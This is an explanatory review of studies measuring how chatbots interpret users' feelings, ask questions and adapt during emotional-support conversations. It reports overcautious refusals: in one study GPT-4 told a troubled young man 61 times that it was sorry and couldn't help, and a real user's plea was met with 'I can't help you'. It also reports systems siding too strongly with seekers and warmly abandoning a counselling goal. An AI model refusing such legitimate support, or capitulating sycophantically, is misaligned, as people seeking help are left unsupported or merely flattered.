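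However, some of the gap comes from how the test was built. Cuadra and colleagues' example of a strong human interpretation is a comment by someone whose spouse had also survived a school shooting and was "emotionally numb to it". Such personal stories earn full marks, but a chatbot would have to make them up, and the study does not show how many of the human points came from them. The study also compared the most upvoted human comments with unselected model replies, and scored both with a classifier trained on human forum posts.

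Under one set-up, 61 of GPT-4's 65 answers were refusals, so its near-zero score for interpretation mostly reflects those refusals and is weak evidence of how well it could have interpreted the post. In *PsyEval*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 questions from a Chinese counselling site, told it to answer like a mental-health professional and supplied a list of strategies to follow. Its answers still scored below the human ones on both interpretation and exploration, but by less than 0.3 points on each. The two studies differ in language, prompts and scoring, so their scores aren't comparable, but GPT-4 evidently could answer a troubled person without refusing.

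The study still supports the fairly modest claim that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompted in these ways in September 2023, showed less understanding in their replies than people on Reddit did. Cuadra and colleagues go further when they write that "today's LLMs do not understand empathy", which low scores for a model's replies can't establish.

### Did people ask more questions?

The evidence that chatbots explore less than people is much weaker. The human average of 0.06 on the first post amounts to about four points in total across more than 60 comments. On the school-shooting post, people scored exactly zero, and all three GPT-3.5 set-ups scored higher. People asked noticeably more only on the third post, and even there they averaged 0.34 out of 2. Cuadra and colleagues describe the human comments as "significantly more effective" at both interpreting and exploring, but they report no significance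 test, and their exploration scores hardly support the description.

People on Reddit don't usually ask strangers many questions. The hand-labelled Reddit replies from Sharma and colleagues average 0.28 for exploration, not far above GPT-3.5's 0.18 on the crisis statements and well below Replika's 1.07 and Character.ai's 0.76. Forum comments may be a poor standard for chatbots, because someone who comments on a post may never come back to read the answer, whereas a chatbot is there for the next message.

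The crisis statements are in some ways a better test of exploration. "I am sad" already names the feeling, which leaves little to interpret, but it gives almost no other detail, so the natural response is to ask what happened. GPT-4 and Bard almost never asked, which is a shortcoming in a supporter whether or not people on Reddit also fail to ask.

Replika's high exploration score also needs caution. Generic questions count as weak exploration, so Replika could have averaged 1.07 by asking a generic question in 42 of its 45 replies and a specific one in only three. Its interpretation score was zero, which makes it look rather like ELIZA, asking plenty of questions but showing no sign of understanding the answers. Replika and Character.ai also received each round of prompts in one continuing chat, so a user who told Replika "I am sad" might already have told it that they had been raped and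 beaten. Bing, Bard and ChatGPT's standard set-up started a new chat for each prompt.

The classifier could instead have scored the GPT models too low. If it cut replies off as early as the retrained version that Jisun used did, it would have missed any question at the end of a long reply. That can't explain the zeros for GPT-4's refusals, which are short, but it could have lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, which tended to write long replies.

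### Limitations and proposed remedies

Cuadra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know what text the models had learned from, so they couldn't rule out that it resembled their Reddit posts. This is a smaller worry for two of the three posts, which were less than a month old when the models answered them. The researchers also note that the classifier consistently treated "I'm sorry" as an emotional reaction, and that they don't know how well it took context into account. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues had already found that such classifiers largely ignore context. Cuadra and colleagues also write that the classifier was trained on 235,000 conversations, which makes it sound more reliable than it is. Those conversations are the unlabelled exchanges to which Sharma and colleagues applied the finished classifier.

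Another important limitation is that the models' answers varied little when the researchers repeated a prompt, and the researchers did not systematically try other wordings. More than a thousand replies to three posts therefore contain far less information than a thousand replies to a thousand posts would. Cuadra and colleagues recommend that later studies vary the wording, test more models and have people label the replies by hand. They could also have recommended longer conversations, because a single reply can't show whether a chatbot would ask a question in its next message.

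The researchers' simplest remedy is to explain EPITOME's three parts in the prompt and ask the model for more interpretation and exploration. They thought this "may help" but did not test it. They also suggest that other developers learn from how Replika and Character.ai ask questions. In response to the findings about identity, they want developers to train chatbots to condemn discrimination and to offer empathy to people in need who mean no harm. They also want developers to check that safeguards against prejudice don't exclude the people they should protect. For chatbots that do work a person would need a licence to do, such as psychotherapy, they propose certification, security standards or warnings.

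In the meantime, the researchers would give chatbots labels similar to film ratings or the padlock icon in a web browser. A chatbot that is good at exploration, for example, might carry a badge for it. Badges could help people choose a chatbot if each one covered a separate skill and was based on a better test. Under this study's scoring, GPT-4 would have earned a badge for emotional reaction because it told a young man 61 times that it was sorry and couldn't help.

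## Do newer chatbots interpret what a user feels?

GPT-4's refusals in 2023 left open how well a model interprets feelings when it does answer. Later studies have thousands of actual answers to examine. Whether those answers interpret what a user feels depends on what counts as interpretation, which can be divided into three depths.

At the first depth, a reply restates what the person said, such as "You failed statistics again, and your parents don't know." At the second, it names a feeling that the person did not name, such as shame. At the third, it interprets what the event means in the person's circumstances, for example that the student is coping with the failure alone because they have hidden it from the people who might otherwise help.

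Van Duijn and colleagues use an example to explain how people reason about other minds, but it also separates the second depth from the third. A hears that B has made other plans for the evening of their anniversary dinner. Most readers will guess that A feels hurt, and they can usually also explain that this is because the anniversary seems to mean less to B than to A.

A deeper interpretation is not necessarily better, because a detailed reading of someone's family life can be wrong in several ways, while restating their words is fairly safe. EPITOME doesn't separate the second depth of interpretation from the third, so research that uses other measures is more informative here.

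### Ten tactics

The most detailed evidence on the first depth comes from Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They divided supportive messages into phrases and assigned each phrase to one of ten tactics. The table applies their tactics to the failed student and includes the letters they use to describe the order of tactics in a reply.

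| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be upset." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "You failed again, and your parents don't know." |
| Empowerment | E | "You can get through this." |
| Reappraisal | R | "One course doesn't decide your future." |
| Advice | A | "Ask about a retake." |
| Information | I | "Many universities offer free tutoring." |
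| Self-disclosure | | "I failed it twice myself." |
| Assistance | | "I can help you revise." |
| Questioning | | "What happened in the exam?" |

In the first of two studies, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts about relationships, work, travel and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts, for a total of 303 model replies. Three human raters developed the labels and tested their agreement on 100 replies (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78). One of them then labelled the rest.

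The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts. The human reply to each post was its most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. Three newer models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, produced 2,962 replies instead of 3,000 because Microsoft's content rules blocked 38 of the posts sent to GPT-4o. There was too much text to label by hand, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled it.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also had 500 people rate the empathy of the replies from the first study on a five-point scale, without telling them who had written each one. They describe the model replies as well liked and suggest that the models have learned a popular way of being kind. That is plausible, but they did not design the study to find out which arrangement of tactics works best, so the ratings can't show that people liked the replies because of how the tactics were arranged.

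### Nearly every reply paraphrases

The near-zero rates of paraphrasing from 2023 do not hold for the newer models tested. All the replies from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 contained paraphrasing, as did 97 per cent of those from Qwen2.5. In the second study, the figures were 99.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 99.8 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 95.2 per cent for Qwen3. The psychology-trained writers paraphrased in 91 per cent of their replies.

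The prompt and the measure probably explain more of the difference than newer technology does. GPT-4 Turbo is a close relative of the GPT-4 that kept telling people it couldn't help, but this time the prompt began "You are a peer supporter" and asked for an empathic response. The measure is also more lenient. A reply can count as paraphrasing even if it only repeats the facts, whereas under EPITOME only replies that infer a feeling or an experience can get the top interpretation score.

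It is unclear how many of the replies reached the second depth. The raters' instructions count "You must be terrified" as paraphrasing, along with plain restatements such as "You said you just left your job". A model could therefore reach 99 per cent whether it identified unspoken feelings constantly or never. Claude's labels also contain some errors. On the hand-labelled replies from the first study, it scored 0.74 for paraphrasing on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels and has a perfect score of 1.

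### One template for most replies

The models also used their tactics in much the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe this order with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. They first turned each reply into a string of letters, one per tactic, and counted several pieces of advice in a row as a single A. Their longest template is:

^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+

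The symbol ^ marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", a question mark means the item before it is optional, and a plus sign means the item before it occurs one or more times. So [PV]+ matches P, V, PV, VPVP and so on.

GPT-4 Turbo, for example, used the template to reply to a user who had written about flying into a rage over a video game, to the point of self-harm.

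| Part of the template | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| ^X? | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| [PV]+ | A restatement of the rage and frustration, and reassurance that passion for a game is understandable |
| [XE]? | "it's concerning that" |
| [AIP]+ | A restatement of the extreme reactions and self-harm |
| [VXER]+ | Approval of the user for recognising the problem |
| [AIP]+ | Time limits, deep breathing and exercise, with reasons for each |
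| [VXER]+ | A reminder that everyone has bad luck and "it's okay to lose" |
| [AIP]+ | Advice to talk to someone the user trusts and to consider a therapist |

The reply then ends with a few reassurances that the template doesn't cover, so the template matches 80.8 per cent of its tactics. The reply clearly responds to this user's message, but its advice would suit almost anyone who loses their temper over a game. It names the rage but offers no interpretation of what lies behind it, and it mentions the self-harm but includes no question about it.

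The next table shows how many replies fit the template, or fit one of its shorter versions from beginning to end. The last column gives the average share of the tactics in those replies that the match covers.

| Writer | Replies that fit (%) | Tactics covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Psychology-trained writers | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
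| Qwen2.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from the first study's replies, partly by hand and partly with an automated search, so it should fit those replies well. The second study is a fairer test, and most of its model replies also fit the template. Models from three companies therefore share a pattern of replying, though they could easily have differed.

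The contrast between models and people is less clear than the figures of 83 and 6 per cent suggest. Of the Reddit comments, 68.2 per cent contained self-disclosure, which has no letter in the template, so a comment that began with "The same thing happened to me" could not match it. The models never disclosed anything about themselves in the first study. The comparison is also between one model at a time and many people, either 27 participants or the people who wrote a thousand comments, and a single experienced counsellor might also have a template.

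Some of the psychology-trained writers may have used a chatbot. The researchers discarded obvious cases but admit that others could remain, which would make the 40 per cent too high. Alternatively, training in psychology may teach people to write somewhat like a chatbot. The frequency of each tactic in the models' replies correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its frequency in these writers' replies, while the correlation between the two groups of people was only 0.37. Models thus seem to use tactics in roughly the same proportions as psychology graduates do, but their replies vary much less.

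### Few questions

Gueorguieva and colleagues list asking questions among the things that people do and models almost never do. In the first study, which had 101 replies from each model, 5.9 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, compared with 10.9 per cent of Llama 3.1's and 0.9 per cent of Qwen2.5's.

Llama's question rate may be a copying error, since the paper gives the same 10.9 per cent for its offers of assistance, but the match could also be a coincidence. The other two models made no offers of assistance, so their question rates don't raise the same doubt. If anything, the counts make the models look better than they are, because the category can include generic questions like "How are you feeling?" and even the first half of "Have you tried talking to someone?"

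The researchers asked the models for 100 to 150 words and gave the human writers no limit, which might have left the models less room for questions. But GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit, averaging 234 words, the same as the human writers, and still asked almost nothing. A more serious limitation, as in the 2024 study, is that every model wrote only one reply to each post, so a chatbot that comforts first and asks questions later would seem not to ask any.

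### Can models identify a feeling nobody has named?

Psychologists have standard tests of how well someone interprets another person's feelings, and models do well on some of them. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) gave four such tests to eleven models between June and November 2024. The newest were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding is a multiple-choice test that describes situations and asks which emotion the person in each is most likely to feel. GPT-4o answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, Claude 73 per cent and Gemini 71 per cent, while 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney had averaged 71 per cent. Williams and Rosman conclude that large models "consistently outperformed humans" on tests of this kind. Their figures clearly support this only for GPT-4o, since Gemini equalled the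 students and Microsoft's Copilot scored 59 per cent.

All three of the newest models got perfect scores on the Strange Stories test, which asks why characters tell white lies or attempt a double bluff. The human comparison groups were children, so the result doesn't show that the models understand such stories better than adults do. The models' training data may also have included well-known psychological tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that passed a classic test about chocolate hidden in a cupboard but often failed after small changes, such as giving the cupboard transparent doors.

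A third test used photographs of people's eyes, which matter little to a chatbot that only reads text. The fourth, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, asks people how they respond emotionally to others. GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology students scored about 45. Williams and Rosman take this as evidence that models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy.

That is nearly the reverse of the 2024 finding that chatbots offered sympathy without understanding, but the two results are compatible. The questionnaire records a model's descriptions of itself, so a model trained to deny having feelings would score low however warmly it wrote to users. In the situational test, the model picks an emotion from the options provided, but a user who writes about failing statistics doesn't ask the chatbot to identify an emotion or give it options.

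### Feelings hidden behind polite words

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models released in 2025 on a harder benchmark, FACET, which has 480 items in both English and Chinese. In one part, a model must choose the right emotion from a list of 62, or several emotions where feelings are mixed. An answer counts only if it matches the experts' label exactly.

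One set of items covers what Lv and colleagues call apparent emotions, though some of these still require a small inference. A newcomer to a big city says that his colleagues stop talking when he comes in and that he will always be an outsider. The correct answer is loneliness, a word he never uses. In the hidden-emotion items, the speaker's words, taken literally, don't match the feeling. Mary, who has found that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend, tells him that he and his ex are chatting so happily and asks whether she should leave them to it. The experts' answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

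These are the English results. The first three columns give percentages correct. The third is an average that also includes predicting emotions, judging what is socially appropriate and recognising a crisis. The last column gives Elo ratings for the models' replies in conversation, as HEART does.

| Model | Apparent emotion | Hidden emotion | All tests | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
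| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 57.4 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 1079 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 46.9 | 30.8 | 49.7 | 1080 |
| Grok-4 | 52.8 | 30.6 | 47.1 | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 1263 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47.5 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 1150 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.3 | 24.2 | 39.8 | 891 |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. The same was true in Chinese, although the gap was usually smaller. GPT-5 identified 57.6 per cent of the hidden emotions in Chinese.

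The scores look low partly because the test is strict. Many of the 62 labels must be similar in meaning, and a model gets no credit for choosing a label close to the right one. Lv and colleagues also chose the labels with Chinese emotional expression in mind, which may have made the English version harder. They compare the models only with each other and with the experts' labels, so these figures don't show how well an ordinary reader would do.

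Lv and colleagues' analysis of the errors is more useful than the totals. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models classified the junior colleague as feeling aggrieved, while the experts saw aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues found that models regularly misclassified restrained resistance as hurt. A chatbot with this tendency would comfort people who are annoyed.

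### Does a right answer carry over into a reply?

A model that can pick "hurt" from a list doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it comforts somebody. Van Duijn and colleagues review research on the gap between predicting what others think and acting on the prediction. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a game in which two players do best if they agree on an option but prefer different ones, so taking turns is a sensible solution. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would take turns, yet chose its own preferred option every round. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before making its own.

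Models seem to contain some of the information a good reply requires. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that distinguish the current speaker's feelings from the other party's. Altering such representations changed the model's behaviour. This fits what Bollepally and colleagues found in a much smaller model, which contained information about the user's emotion but reflected it only weakly in its reply.

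FACET allows a rough comparison between what chatbots know, as measured by tests, and how well they reply. Across nine models, the correlation between test scores and reply scores (the last two columns of the table) is −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the data are compatible with a moderate link in either direction. But the test scores are not a reliable guide to which of these chatbots writes the best replies. GPT-5 came second on the tests in both languages, but eighth in English conversation and last in Chinese.

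One of the Chinese conversations shows what a reply can miss at the third depth. A woman takes the day off for her wedding anniversary and prepares a candlelit dinner. Her husband comes home at ten without a gift, and she forces herself to smile through the meal. Only the week before, he had reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated the woman's feelings, then moved on to ways of communicating, with a list of options. Doubao wrote that her husband could remember a colleague's occasion "yet somehow forgot your most important day".

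Doubao's sentence explains why the evening hurt the woman so much by contrasting two facts she had supplied. It adds no other facts and names no new emotion, so a reply can reach the third depth using only the material of the first, if it selects the right details. "You must be feeling very sad", part of the formulaic reply that Lv and colleagues give for the same story, names an emotion but would fit any disappointment. They chose these examples to illustrate the difference and don't count how often each model reached the third depth.

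GPT-5's low rating is an average across five qualities, so it doesn't measure understanding alone. In English, GPT-5 was second best at helping users regulate their emotions but last for natural expression and for matching the user's tone. It was also second to last for empathetic understanding, the quality closest to interpretation, so style only partly explains the low rating.

The results also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, compared the replies. It ranked its own seventh in English, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much. But Lv and colleagues chose it partly because it was good at penalising replies that are "correct but formulaic", which may have contributed to the low ratings it gave a model with formulaic replies.

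GPT-5's high rating in HEART came from different judges and against different opponents, and HEART's three-sentence limit leaves no room for a list of options. FACET penalised English replies only when they were longer than 300 words. GPT-5 may therefore be able to write a perceptive sentence or two but tend to bury them under advice when it has the space.

FACET uses separate items to test whether a model can identify feelings and how it replies to someone seeking support, so it can't show whether GPT-5 recognised a feeling and left it out of its reply or never recognised it. A more direct test would give the model the same message twice, once as a quiz question about the writer's feelings and once as a request for support, and check whether the emotion it picked in the quiz appears in its reply.

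## Do chatbots ask about feelings and adjust as a conversation goes on?

A chatbot that can't tell what someone feels can ask. It might ask the student who failed statistics whether they are more upset about the exam or about telling their parents. Suppose the student answers, "Telling them. My dad paid for the course." A good supporter would use that answer, perhaps by asking what the student expects their father to say. If the student instead answers, "I don't want to talk about my parents," the supporter would avoid the subject for a while.

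Following up in this fuller sense means asking a specific question, using the answer and changing course when the person resists. A single reply can contain the question, but it can't show what happens after the answer. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, one participant began to follow up only after the first reply. After some coaching, this person comforted a character whose father had died, starting with the hollow reply "im so sorry to hear that. im here for you". When the character mentioned things he wished he had said to his father, the participant asked what he had most wanted his father to know and, after hearing the answer, asked for his fondest memory.

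### One reply late in a conversation

*HEART* tested whether a supporter can use what a seeker has already said. People and models read 300 dialogue histories and wrote the supporter's next message for each. The histories came from an older collection of conversations in which one crowdworker described a stressful situation and another, with brief training, offered support. The conversations averaged about seven turns and were cut off where the seeker revealed distress or asked for help.

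Sixteen models each wrote one message for each conversation history. Twelve people, some of them clinicians, also wrote messages. Three of them answered each history, for a total of 900 human messages. Five raters then compared each pair of messages without knowing who had written them and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically.

Raters preferred a model's message to a person's in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 35.8 per cent, while 17.4 per cent were ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's message about 57 per cent of the time, a clear but not overwhelming lead. The paper reports these ties but also says that judges could not declare one, so the exact split is a little uncertain.

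Two of *HEART*'s five scores come closer to measuring whether a message followed up on anything, which an overall preference doesn't show. Attunement is how well a message tracks the details and emotional signals in the conversation. Resonance is how well it moves the conversation forward, for example with a relevant question, a practical next step or help in working out what the seeker needs. LLM judges assigned these scores, some of which appear below.

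| Writer | Attunement | Resonance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-o3 | 83.1 | 70.7 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 77.2 | 85.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| Best human | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Supporters in the original conversations | 22.5 | 15.1 |

Eight of the 16 models beat the best human on attunement, and nine did so on resonance. The "best human" is apparently the top-scoring of the three human messages for each history, rather than one person, which makes the models' lead more impressive. However, the supporters from the original conversations came second to last on both scores, ahead of only Llama 3.1 70B, so whether a model does better than people at this task depends on which people it is compared with.

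The attunement scores are reasonable evidence that the best models use what a seeker has told them. Resonance is a poorer measure of following up, because a message can score highly by giving advice without asking a question. The LLM judges also tend to favour generic warmth in ambiguous cases, which an attunement score should penalise.

Several of the paper's authors work for Hippocratic AI, the company behind Polaris 4.0, which came second overall and first for resonance. Blind rating makes it harder to favour a particular model, but Polaris could still have an advantage because the researchers chose the dialogues, the scoring scheme and the required length, and a company usually builds its products around its own idea of a good reply.

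The developers also labelled the messages with 15 strategies, such as validating emotions, asking for clarification and offering a different perspective. The gap in frequency between each group's most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 points for the four model families compared. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people varied their approach more. This is partly because the models were prompted to acknowledge feelings in one to three sentences. The human figure also combines the habits of 12 writers.

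### Four turns with a cooperative seeker

*HEART* stops before anyone can answer the model's question. Kumar and colleagues let the conversation continue in a side experiment for a paper about human empathy. To find out how similar people's messages would be if everyone wrote like a chatbot, they had four models play the supporter in the same exercise their human participants had done.

Each model held 100 conversations, 20 for each of five troubles such as a lost job or a parent's death. It wrote four messages per conversation. GPT-4o played the seeker and followed a background story about somebody who wanted others to acknowledge their pain and was tired of platitudes. The supporter's prompt described the conversation as practice in empathic communication and asked for replies that were "concise, emotionally responsive, and conversational". An LLM judge, which the paper's methods identify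 as GPT-4o, then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on several behaviours. These are the medians:

| Supporter | Encouraging elaboration | Demonstrating understanding | Giving unsolicited advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Encouraging elaboration, much like exploration, means asking questions that prompt the seeker to say more about their experiences and emotions. By the same kind of scoring, 18 per cent of the human participants did this effectively, although 74 per cent thought they had.

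The result shows that recent models can keep a seeker talking and hold back advice when prompted to be emotionally responsive. It is much weaker evidence of what they do when a user opens an ordinary chat and mentions a bad week. The models were prompted to do nearly what the judge rewarded. The seeker also made the task easier by always answering in two or three sentences and never wanting a practical solution.

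GPT-4o was the seeker, the judge and one of the supporters in this experiment. It scored itself lowest of the supporters, so it probably didn't favour itself. A bigger limitation is that the three newer models averaged between 11.27 and 11.58 out of 12 overall, which leaves almost no room to tell a good supporter from an excellent one.

Another analysis in the same paper suggests that the newer models' advantage doesn't come from asking more questions. The researchers matched each sentence to the kinds of message they had found in the human conversations:

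| Share of labels (%) | People before coaching | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 17.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| Validating emotions | 9.0 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Giving advice | 19.2 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, but it devoted about the same share of its messages to encouraging elaboration as people did, and less than GPT-4o. The models differed from people far more in how much they validated emotions. The newer models also gave about half as much advice as GPT-4o. Perhaps a question matters more when it comes with less advice. The matching was automatic and fairly crude, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

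Neither analysis establishes how specific the questions were. The models' messages varied much less from conversation to conversation than people's did, so the models may have used stock questions. "What's been the hardest part of this for you?", for example, invites elaboration but suits nearly any problem. Lv and colleagues quote a better question from Doubao, which was specific to the user's situation. It asked the woman whose husband came home late on their anniversary whether forcing a smile through dinner had felt like having something stuck in her chest.

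### Why single replies contain so few questions

These results seem to contradict the counts that Gueorguieva and colleagues made, in which between 1 and 11 per cent of model replies to Reddit posts contained a question. More turns mean more chances to ask, but that explains only a little. GPT-4 Turbo asked something in 5.9 per cent of its single replies. If it asked at the same rate in every turn of a four-turn conversation, the probability of at least one question would be

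1 − (1 − 0.059)⁴ ≈ 0.22

So nearly four in five conversations would contain no questions, and the median score could not reach 4 or 5.

The situation is a more likely cause than newer models, since GPT-4o is only slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo and already scored 4. A Reddit post usually tells the whole story to strangers, and the models had to answer it in a single reply. A simulated seeker opens with "I lost my dad last week.. I still can't believe he's really gone.." and then waits for a response. With so little information, a model almost has to ask a question, and it leaves advice for later because the prompt asks for concise, conversational replies.

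The measurements differ too: people labelled the Reddit replies phrase by phrase, while a model gave each conversation an overall score. Neither study tested both single replies and conversations, so we can't tell exactly how much each difference affects the results. But a low question count in a single reply is poor evidence that the same model would ask nothing in a conversation.

### What users noticed in their own chats

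Simulated seekers can't report whether they felt understood. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from real users. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot about things they needed help with. About 30 per cent of the conversations were about personal issues, and the rest about work problems or tasks such as writing. Right after each conversation, users went back through it and rated every reply for empathy.

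The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the ratings describe an older generation of chatbots. Conversations averaged ten turns, which left ample room for questions, but Suh and colleagues found that the chatbots rarely asked any to check their assumptions. One user wanted a plan for losing weight and preparing for a week of backpacking, and had to correct the chatbot four times before getting a usable one. The user said follow-up questions would have been appropriate but "never really occurred". Another described a conflict with a close friend and received five possible solutions, which felt like a general answer to a personal question.

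Some conversations failed even earlier. A user who felt guilty and heartbroken about suing their sister got the same refusal GPT-4 had given in the tests by Cuadra and colleagues. The user called this "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'".

The average ratings were kinder than these comments. After each conversation, users rated the chatbot on seven qualities from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Average rating |
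|---|---|
| Responding appropriately, including knowing when to give advice | 4.13 |
| Showing interest and curiosity | 3.87 |
| Considering the user's particular circumstances | 3.85 |
| Remembering and using earlier details | 3.83 |

The table leaves out three qualities. The bottom three it lists relate most closely to following up, and each scored significantly lower than responding appropriately. But the differences are small, and users who rated a chatbot highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on all of them, so their answers may mostly reflect a general impression.

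Conversations in which the user rated at least one reply as poor were rated much lower for empathy overall, by 0.66 points after the researchers adjusted for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. The poor reply may not have caused the lower overall rating, because the same person gave both ratings within minutes and general annoyance could have lowered both. Conversations with a poor reply were also about two turns longer, so the chatbot had more chances to give one.

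Suh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to read 672 of the conversations and predict how empathic the user had found the chatbot, on five levels. It was right 48.7 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common level would have been right 47 per cent of the time. Prediction is difficult partly because users don't always say what they want. One marked a chatbot down for not suggesting videos, though the user had never asked for any. A high score from an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that a real user would feel understood. This doesn't invalidate the scores for encouraging elaboration, because a judge may be much better at recognising a question than at predicting satisfaction.

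### When the person resists

A user in the same study wrote that they were worried about making progress on several projects, and the chatbot offered seven suggestions. When the user replied that this was a lot and "kind of overwhelming", the chatbot apologised and offered three more. It responded to the complaint with a shorter list, but it never asked what was so overwhelming.

*HEART* includes a small test with angry seekers, for which a language model rewrote the seeker's side of 20 conversations. The seeker was angry from the start, grew angrier or suddenly became angry halfway through, and every conversation ended with a hostile message from them. The best models lost their lead on these conversations and only equalled the average human. People were more likely than models to name the tension, for example by acknowledging the seeker's mistrust, or to set a boundary. Models tended to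 repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked with calmer seekers.

Twenty dialogues are too few for a firm conclusion, and the developers call this part exploratory. The rewriting also did not change the supporter's earlier lines, so a seeker could become furious at a supporter who then carried on as if nothing had happened, which is an odd conversation for a person or a chatbot to continue.

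Longer conversations with difficult seekers show similar problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) began *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* by asking eight experienced counsellors to imitate difficult clients in chats with Chinese support systems. The counsellors complained that many systems offered brief empathy and then advice, without exploring the person's feelings or how the problem had arisen. The systems also struggled to draw out people who gave very short answers, and some took the seeker's side too strongly.

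Yang and colleagues then built a simulated seeker that could be guarded, terse or dismissive of help. They tested 17 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on 50 cases with this seeker and again with a cooperative one. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns. An LLM judge scored the conversations on several measures, including guided exploration, which is whether a system helps the seeker clarify the problem through open questions, reflection and summaries before it suggests anything.

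Nearly all the systems scored substantially lower with the difficult seeker. Large general-purpose models did better than programs built for emotional support, but even the strongest had trouble keeping the seeker engaged and improving their mood. This was partly because the test had a 30 per cent chance of forcing the simulated seeker into a worse mood on each turn. All 17 supporters were also programs, so the experiment can't show that a counsellor would have done better. The lower scores show that good results with cooperative seekers, like those in the four-turn conversations, shouldn't be generalised to everyone who needs support.

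A chatbot can also adjust to a user without giving in. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) studies motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers prompted a model to write two kinds of deliberately bad reply to a client who pushes back. In one, the counsellor argues, warns and moralises. In the other, the counsellor stays warm but gives up the purpose of the session, agreeing that change is probably unnecessary or too hard. The paper warns that preference training can make counselling models more attuned to the client but less persistent.

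If the student says there is no point in retaking statistics, replying "You're right, it isn't for everyone" would be warm but would give up too early. Asking "What makes it feel pointless now?" would accept the student's resistance without treating the matter as settled. A judge who scores only warmth might well prefer the first reply, even though the second is better.

### Coming back to a feeling weeks later

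Within one conversation, a chatbot can usually read everything the user has written. Over weeks or months, it has to find the right earlier message and recognise that it matters now. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who feels overwhelmed by a sister's engagement. The reaction makes sense only to someone who remembers the user's breakup, which came up in an earlier conversation.

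*A-MBER* (2026) points out that earlier memory benchmarks check whether a model retains facts and keeps them up to date, but not whether it uses past conversations to interpret what a user feels now. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing this by having a model choose a memory that fits the need behind a user's distress and work it into a supportive reply. But its instructions tell the model to recall a memory in every round, so it can't show whether a chatbot would return to a feeling unprompted.

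*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, covering periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4 per cent of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. For those that did, the median distance back to the earlier message was 2,157 messages.

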